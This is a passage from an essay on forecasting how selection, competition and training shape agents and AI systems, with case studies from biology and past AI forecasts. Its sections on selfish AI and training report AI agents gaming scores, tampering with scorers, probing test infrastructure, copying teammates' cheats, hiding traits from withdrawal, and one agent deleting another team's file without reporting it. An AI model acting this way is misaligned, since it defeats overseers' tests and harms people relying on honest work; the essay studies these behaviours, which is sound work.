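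Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, because those that don't are unlikely to stay in business. Alchian's claim is safer, because a firm only has to cover its costs while competing with its actual rivals to survive, and the best possible strategy may be one that no firm has tried. The economist Sidney Winter added in 1964 that selection also needs firms to keep their habits, because a firm gains little from setting the right price by chance one year if it sets the wrong price the next.

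Selection can also be very weak. If a trait makes firms grow 1 per cent faster each year, the firms that have it take about 221 years to go from 10 per cent of the market to half. Chad Syverson's 2011 review of productivity research reports that, in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Competition had evidently not removed the less productive plants.

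Changing conditions can even reverse the forecast. Suppose heavy borrowing multiplies a firm's size relative to its rivals by 1.5 in a boom year and by 0.6 in a slump year, and the two kinds of year alternate. Borrowers then lose a tenth of their relative size every two years (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), although the average of the two multipliers is 1.05. A forecaster who had seen only booms would expect borrowers to take over.

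Selection also acts on bundles of traits. Customers choose between whole products, so a firm that makes an excellent engine can survive with a wasteful head office, and rivals who copy the firm may copy the head office too.

### Predictions that biologists made in advance

Some of the best evidence that selection allows real forecasts concerns wasps. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton considered species whose sons mate only at the site where they hatch, while the daughters mate there and leave. If n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs at a site, selection should favour a share of sons equal to

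(n − 1) / (2n).

When only one mother uses the site, her sons compete with each other to mate with their own sisters, so extra sons are a waste. The formula gives zero sons, which in practice means just enough to fertilise the daughters.

Suppose two mothers each lay 100 eggs at the same site, and half of each mother's eggs become sons. Each mother has 50 daughters, and her sons mate with 50 of the 100 daughters at the site, so she passes on her genes through daughters and sons' matings a total of 100 times. If one mother switches to 25 sons, she has 75 daughters. Her sons are now a third of the males and mate with a third of the 125 daughters, or about 42, so her total rises to 117. Once both mothers have 25 sons, the 25 per cent that the formula predicts, neither can gain by changing. With five mothers the figure is 40 per cent, and with very many it approaches half.

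Fig wasps are a good test of Hamilton's prediction because the mothers crawl into a fig and die there, so a researcher can count them. In 1985, Allen Herre reported that the share of sons rose with the number of mothers in three species in Panama, as Hamilton had predicted. Inbreeding makes a wasp mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons, and correcting the formula for this lowers the predicted share of sons for two mothers from 25 to about 21 per cent. The more inbred species did have a smaller share of sons at a given number of mothers. The formula predicted these patterns better than it predicted the exact percentages. In later work, Herre found that wasps came closest to the predicted shares in the situations their species met most often, so selection had adapted them less well to rare ones.

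A more famous prediction concerns the naked mole-rat. In eusocial species, such as ants and termites, a queen breeds and workers help instead of breeding. Hamilton had suggested that an unusual genetic system favours this in ants, bees and wasps by making sisters more closely related to each other than to their own offspring. The zoologist Richard Alexander put more weight on ecology, and especially on parents who could push their offspring into working for them in a protected nest, as Gadagkar (2021) recounts in *More Fun Than Fun*. Critics replied that birds and mammals are devoted parents too, so some of them should be eusocial.

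Alexander responded by working out what such an animal would be like. *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (Braude, 1997) lists 12 features, which Alexander based largely on termites that nest inside the logs they eat. The nest had to be safe, expandable and close to plenty of food. Few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would be a burrowing rodent that ate large roots. It would live in hard clay in the African tropics, where plants store water underground. Its main predator would be something like a snake, which one or a few defenders could stop in a tunnel.

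Alexander described the animal in lectures in 1975 and 1976. In Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan called it a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat. Jennifer Jarvis had studied that species' physiology, but nobody yet knew how its colonies worked. Jarvis and others later confirmed that the species was eusocial.

The match is less impressive than 12 correct guesses out of 12. Many of the features follow from one another, since an animal that lives on big tropical tubers is likely to live underground and in a dry place. Vaughan recognised an animal that zoologists already knew, so its diet and habitat were not discoveries. Braude's account also appeared two decades after the lectures. Only the colony's social system was new. Alexander's theory gave a reason to expect it, while Hamilton's genetic explanation didn't, because mammals lack the genetic system of ants and bees.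 Alexander had not claimed that such an animal must exist. The Damaraland mole-rat, which biologists also class as eusocial, digs in sand, so hard clay isn't essential to eusociality.

### What a capable agent must know

If competition or training keeps only agents that can achieve many goals, a forecaster may be able to predict something about what those agents contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such agents must have a world model, meaning estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. Researchers also use the term for other things, such as models that generate video (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

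The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may involve a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences or any particular design.

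Anyone who can watch the agent respond to different goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, the estimate is accurate to within about 10.5 percentage points, and with 5,001 steps, to within about one point.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Say a robot knows how often a sticking door opens when pushed, and an experimenter doesn't. The experimenter tells the robot to push the door 100 times and make one of two statements true, either that the door opened at most 20 times or that it opened more than 20 times. The robot has to commit to one statement with its first move. If it picks "more than 20", the experimenter tries 21, then 22, and so on. If the robot changes its answer at about 30, the door opens about 30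 per cent of the time. A robot with a badly wrong estimate would keep choosing the less likely statement and fail too often to meet the theorem's requirement.

The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals end after a single step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, because it can pick the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work. The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. In the 51-step example, the error for an event with a 1 per cent chance could be as large as 2.1 percentage points, so the agent may not know that the event can happen.

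Real agents often handle most goals well but fail badly at a few, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Richens and colleagues trained such agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The researchers could still recover the world's rules from the agents with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their world.

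None of this shows what an agent will want. The experimenter chooses the goals, so the robot's answers show what it knows about the door but not whether it would open the door if left alone. To infer a goal from behaviour, a forecaster must already know or assume the agent's world model, and Bellot and colleagues assume one in their work on later choices. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

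### Would competition favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks argues that forecasters can use natural selection to predict something about how AI systems will behave towards people. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and users adopt some more than others. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it.

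Competition favors AI agents with fewer restrictions. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it will usually do better, and other firms will copy it. Companies and armies that keep people in charge of decisions will fall behind those that don't. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful ones will take its customers. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could eventually last minutes, which would leave people little time to react.

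Selection can give us reason to expect agents to seek resources even if they haven't worked out that resources would help them reach their goals. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a simulation in which agents that were better at gathering resources reproduced more, so their traits spread. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry considers selection a sounder reason to worry about selfish AI than the argument that agents will seek resources because they are useful, since biologists have seen selection produce aggressive creatures many times.

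In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich nevertheless reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They point out that Lewontin's conditions also hold for livestock and pets, which breeders have made docile through selection. AI development is less like evolution in the wild because developers can predict some of the effects of a change before they make it, redesign a system completely, and borrow ideas from competitors. Fierce competition between aircraft makers needn't produce aggressive aircraft. Boudry and Friederich do accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they copied themselves without human supervision.

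In a paper summarised by The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. But in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they think breeding could go wrong too, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour in tests. Tests can easily miss a rare but disastrous failure, just as a thousand games can miss a rare flaw in a chess program. The comparison with livestock is also imperfect, because breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at outwitting the farmer, while buyers of AI pay for intelligence, which could help a system outwit people.

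The Price equation can make this dispute more precise. A trait that gets a system copied 1.5 times as often stops spreading if people find and withdraw a third of the systems that have it in each round. Buyers can withdraw a system by refusing to renew its contract. A law can require every company to withdraw such systems at once, so that a careful developer doesn't lose business to a careless one. But withdrawal also favors systems that hide the trait. If some hide it well enough that people catch only a tenth of them, those systems still multiply by 1.35 each round. Hendrycks similarly notes that merely appearing useful can help a product spread.

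### Training as a test case

Training is selection by a criterion that people choose. Reinforcement learning, for example, strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), the researcher Alex Iacob says that a test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it". A fixed test therefore limits how far an agent can progress, and Iacob's team is trying to avoid this limit by making the test harder as the agent improves.

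The obvious forecast is that systems will learn to game their scores wherever this is easier than doing the task and goes undetected. AI researchers call this reward hacking. The safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

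| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

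AI developers generally rely on reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who knew only that would have predicted the same rate of gaming for all these models and been badly wrong about most of them. The forecast that gaming would appear was right, but it didn't include a rate. To estimate one, a forecaster also needs to know what else the training rewarded or punished and how much of the gaming the developers could see. The developer's name is a poor guide, since the rates for Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

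A model may have a low cheating rate because training made it less willing to cheat, or because training removed only the kinds of cheating that graders notice. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't have trained their models on them, which is some evidence for the first explanation. But pressure can also change how models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes involved cheating. Explicit rules and a threat of failure cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under one of the warnings.

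Monitors can also miss cheating. UK AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds on how much occurred.

Cheating can also spread after training, because agents imitate one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated, including kinds of agent that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Imitation meets Lewontin's condition that later behaviour resembles earlier behaviour, so a forecaster who tests agents one at a time may greatly underestimate how often a team will cheat.

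## Forecasts made before earlier jumps in machine ability

Most forecasts about how competition and training will shape AI systems are too recent to score. But people have made forecasts about machines since the 1950s, and several jumps in ability have tested them.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommend judging a forecast by its original wording and by what people could have known at the time. They also separate the content of a forecast from the basis for it. A forecaster may give a date, say that a method will work, or claim that a whole class of systems will share some behaviour, and may base any of these on a model, a trend, an argument or a hunch.

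Forecasters have a poor record of predicting when AI would match people. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 such predictions made from 1950 to 2012. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made.

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They had recently helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, and they expected programs modelled on human problem-solving to improve quickly. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, 30 years after their deadline, mainly by searching far more positions than a person could.

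David Levy, an international master, was more sceptical. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, recounts that in 1968 Levy bet AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no computer would beat him by 1978. It was a good bet because the deadline made his forecast checkable. Levy won the deciding match but lost one game to the program Chess 4.7, the first game a computer had won against a master. In 1989 Deep Blue's forerunner, Deep Thought, beat Levy 4–0.

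Extrapolating a simple trend would have given a much more accurate forecast than Simon and Newell's. In 1967 the program Mac Hack played at a rating of about 1500, and in 1981 Cray Blitz became the first program with a master's rating, about 2200. At that pace of 50 points a year, a program would have reached Kasparov's level of about 2800 in 1993. But nobody in 1981 knew that progress would stay so steady, and it's easy to pick two programs that give an accurate forecast once the outcome is known.

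Trends in strength could mislead too. In 1990 Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, some of whom went on to build Deep Blue, forecast that a machine examining a billion positions a second would search 14 or 15 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and reach a rating of 3400. Deep Blue ran at about a fifth of that speed. If this reduced its search depth by one move, worth perhaps 200 rating points, it should have scored about 5.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, but it scored 3.5. Six games are too few to measure a rating well, but the forecast was probably too high. Hsu's team was right about the method, and Regan quotes their remark that the computer "reaches the same ends by different means".

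Even Kasparov had trouble interpreting Deep Blue's moves. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a bug made the computer choose a move at random near the end of the first game, and that Kasparov's camp took the move as a sign of very deep calculation.

### Go

Go has far more possible moves than chess, and programmers struggled to write rules for judging who is ahead. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that beating the top players might take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo did so two years later.

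The first warning was AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, the European champion. News of it raised Metaculus forecasters' estimate of the chance that a program would beat a professional from 30 to 90 per cent. Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, still expected to win his March 2016 match against AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He had seen the games against Fan Hui and could tell that AlphaGo had played below his level. But AlphaGo had kept improving in the five months since those games, and Lee lost 4–1.

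Commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake. The move was on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely play in such a position. AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, estimated the chance of a person choosing it at about one in 10,000. The stone later proved useful, and AlphaGo won. People who already knew that the program was strong had good reason to think the move was better than it looked, as they would with an unexpected queen sacrifice by Deep Blue.

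The stronger player can also fail to predict the weaker one. In the fourth game, Lee played a 78th move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. The program played badly after that move and lost.

A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing itself. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky writes that he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

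### Poker

Poker researchers could start from the minimax theorem, which implies that some strategy for two-player poker will at least break even on average if the players alternate seats. A program that played this strategy would also profit when an opponent made certain kinds of mistakes, though it would win less from a weak player than a program built to exploit that player's habits.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus on this principle, but they couldn't use the theorem to work out how close their approximation was. The game has about 10^161 decision points, so Libratus solved a simplified version in advance and recalculated during play. An earlier program, Claudico, had lost to professionals in 2015, and bookmakers made Libratus a four-to-one underdog.

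In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals and won about $1.77 million in chips, or $14.70 a hand with a big blind (the larger forced bet) of $100. The professionals compared notes every evening to look for weaknesses. Each night, Libratus calculated better replies to the bet sizes they had used most, so their probing helped it fix those weaknesses. Its success doesn't rule out a hidden flaw like the one that lets amateurs beat the Go program KataGo.

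The professionals were surprised by how often Libratus bet several times the size of the pot. Such bets can work because a bigger bet lets a player bluff more often without making it profitable to call. If the pot is 100 and a player bets 100 on the last round, an opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even if the bet is a bluff one time in three. If the bet is 300, the opponent risks 300 to win 400, and calling breaks even if the bet is a bluff three times in seven. Theory gave these ratios in advance, but finding the right hands for such bets took an enormous calculation.

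### Training loss and abilities

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p were always 0.25, the loss would be about 1.39.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as models, data and computing power grew. When computing power C was used as efficiently as possible, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, whatever the model is learning to write about.

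This trend held well enough for companies to plan around it, but Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use most extra computing power for larger models did not hold up. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat one four times its size that had been trained with the same computing power.

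OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report describes the best-known successful forecast. Researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. They also forecast its success rate on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one task, models had to judge whether a bet was wise while ignoring its known outcome. Larger models had been doing worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

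A smooth improvement can look like a jump when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A forecaster who knows a model's loss still has to work out which steps matter and how the loss affects each one.

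In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted language models' scores on three tests, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent to the results that later occurred. Specialists in each field did better, at 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Across the 38 settled questions, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. They also did not beat one that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

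Some longer forecasts have done well. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* credits the story with foreseeing training costs above $100 million by 2023 and a fight between the United States and China over chip exports. The story put the fight in 2024, but it began in 2022.

Since about 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them reason for longer and by training them with reinforcement learning. The 2020 formula covers neither method, so it is now a much less complete guide to what a new model can do.

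### Olympiad gold and the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters were further off about mathematics. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school pupils. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and specialists had put it at 8.6 per cent.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out the forecasts that Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made. Christiano, who had looked up old problems and medal thresholds, put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 below 8 per cent. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, put it above 16. If we take those limits as their forecasts, Yudkowsky scored log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit more than Christiano when AI won gold. Christiano would have scored only about 0.13 bits more than Yudkowsky if AI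 had failed, so one surprise can outweigh several years without one.

Readers disagreed about whether the 2025 result met the exact terms of the bet. Christiano had also given AI less than a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem in any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. That forecast did better, at least in 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that the gold-medal models all failed problem 6.

*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that the gold medal could have been forecast from growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Public models could complete 20-minute tasks about 80 per cent of the time, and the post assumes that companies had nine months of further progress. If task length doubles every three months, it reaches 160 minutes in that time, well above the 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. It reaches about 95 minutes if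 it doubles every four months, and only 49 if it doubles every seven. The conclusion therefore depends on the doubling rate, which the writer chose after seeing the result.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives AI a 2 per cent chance of substantially helping to solve one by 2027 and a 40 per cent chance by 2030. The median forecast for 2030, among both experts and superforecasters, was about 20 per cent. Mayland's forecast was higher mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away.

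Hassabis was about right on the date, although a rival solved the problem first. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

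Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, collects the forecasts that the solution overturned. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and prediction markets had given low odds of a solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

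Mayland's 2 per cent for 2027 may still prove a good forecast, because the institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so neither result can count before 2028. Another question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), had a median answer of December 2035, but it requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Rules like these can make a forecast accurate even if the forecaster misjudged what machines can do.

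Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution is hard to date. They distinguished grind, where more work reliably brings the goal closer, from insight, where somebody needs a new idea. The length of Alpöge's proof suggests that AI may turn some insight problems into grind problems, which would make it easier to forecast from computing budgets when they will be solved. Mathematicians will have to study the proof to find out how many new ideas it contains.

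Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis. But he used the story to illustrate what an AI might do with a badly chosen goal, not to forecast that only a dangerous AI could find a proof. Claude also needed far less computing power than the AI in the story.

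### Economic growth or the nature of intelligence?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long argument about how AI would develop, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected that one AI might improve itself until it far surpassed everything else within weeks or hours, which he called "FOOM". He based this on the nature of intelligence, especially the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. Hanson reasoned from economic growth and the history of technology, where most progress comes from many small improvements that spread between firms.

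*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the two men's side predictions by whose reader would have been less surprised by the next 15 years. Yudkowsky did better on two of them. Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed it, and modern AI doesn't use it. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains, while Hanson thought the copies were slightly more likely to come first.

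Hanson did better on three points. Yudkowsky thought AI systems would differ so much that they could hardly share what they had learned, and that improvements to one would seldom help another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for cars. Most leading systems now use the same type of neural network, and engineers routinely reuse parts of one model in another. Yudkowsky also thought good algorithms mattered far more than hardware, and guessed that a 1996 desktop computer might be able to run a mind as smart as a person's. Since 2012, progress has depended on huge increases in computing power.

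This scorecard leaves out a serious miss by Hanson, who predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc's hand-coded facts well before it could learn from ordinary human writing. Language models learned from human writing first. After AlphaGo Zero, Hanson also repeated an estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero showed. Yudkowsky argued that it played better after discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go, which counted against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that it was one more simple tool for a narrow task, and that an economy needs complicated combinations of tools. Language models partly support Hanson's view, because they learn from an enormous body of human writing. But they also do many different jobs with one fairly simple design,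 which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

Yudkowsky has since claimed that he did better overall, saying that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position was. As evidence he cited GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, and recalled arguing that such systems should work across many fields. The scorecard's author searched the debate for that argument and found only looser versions of it. A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that Hanson wouldn't have accepted some of the predictions credited to him either.

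I think the evidence up to late 2026 favors Hanson on how AI has developed, since several companies have advanced together using vast amounts of hardware. Yudkowsky was closer on how general a single system could become. Nobody has yet tested the central claim about an AI that improves itself within weeks.

### The forecasts side by side

The table leaves out Omohundro's list, which got some directions right without giving rates, and the forecasts of falling wages, which depend on automation that hasn't happened yet.

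| Forecast | Based on | Kind of claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion within ten years | Intuition from early programs | Date | 30 years late |
| Levy, 1968: no computer will beat him by 1978 | Intuition | Date | Right |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990: a billion positions a second gives a 3400 rating | Trend | Lasting property | Probably too high |
| Coulom, 2014: perhaps ten years to beat top Go players | Expert intuition | Date | Took two years |
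| Commentators, 2016: move 37 is a mistake | Intuition | Action | Wrong |
| Libratus's builders, 2017: near-equilibrium play will hold up against professionals | Theorem and calculation | Method | Right |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020: loss falls smoothly with computing power | Trend | Lasting property | Held |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020: spend mostly on larger models | Trend | Method | Wrong |
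| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Judgment | Date | It happened |
| Hassabis, 2025: a Millennium problem in about 18 months | Inside knowledge | Date | About right |
| Tao, before the proof: Riemann perhaps in 2050 | Expert intuition | Date | November 2026 |
| Hanson, 2008: AI designs converge and advances spread | Economic history | Lasting property | Right so far |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: algorithms matter far more than hardware | Nature of intelligence | Method | Wrong so far |

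None of these forecasts was based on an agent's goal alone. Everyone knew that Deep Blue and AlphaGo were trying to win, so forecasters disagreed about their skill.

### Hindsight and selective memory

Good forecasters can be hard to recognize at the time. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they expected ten people to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, predicted that AI researchers' optimism would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. Dreyfus was right about both for decades. Yet Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by any reasonable measure available at the time, the Dartmouth proposal deserved more trust than Dreyfus's predictions. Dreyfus went too far, however, in suggesting that digital computers were near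 their limit.

Vague claims are hard to score even afterwards. Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first did this in 1976 if the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem counts, in 1996 if the program had to find the proof by itself, or in 2026 if a general AI had to solve a famous problem.

People also tend to remember their own hits. Nine volunteers assessed 172 predictions that Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, and judged them true or weakly true in 42 per cent of assessments. That is impressive for such specific claims, but reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave much higher scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Lists by other people can have the same bias. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews praises several forecasts from 2024 for their accuracy, including one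 that AI infrastructure spending would reach $520 billion in 2026, when it was heading for $650–700 billion. *2025 in AI predictions* also includes failures, such as a 60 per cent forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

A long list of results may also contain few independent tests. Superforecasters made four big errors about AI in the 2022 tournament, all largely because language models improved faster than they expected. Alexander's dozen features of the naked mole-rat overlapped similarly. Superforecasters didn't underestimate every technology in the tournament, however. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

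A good short-term record may not help much with longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's early questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.
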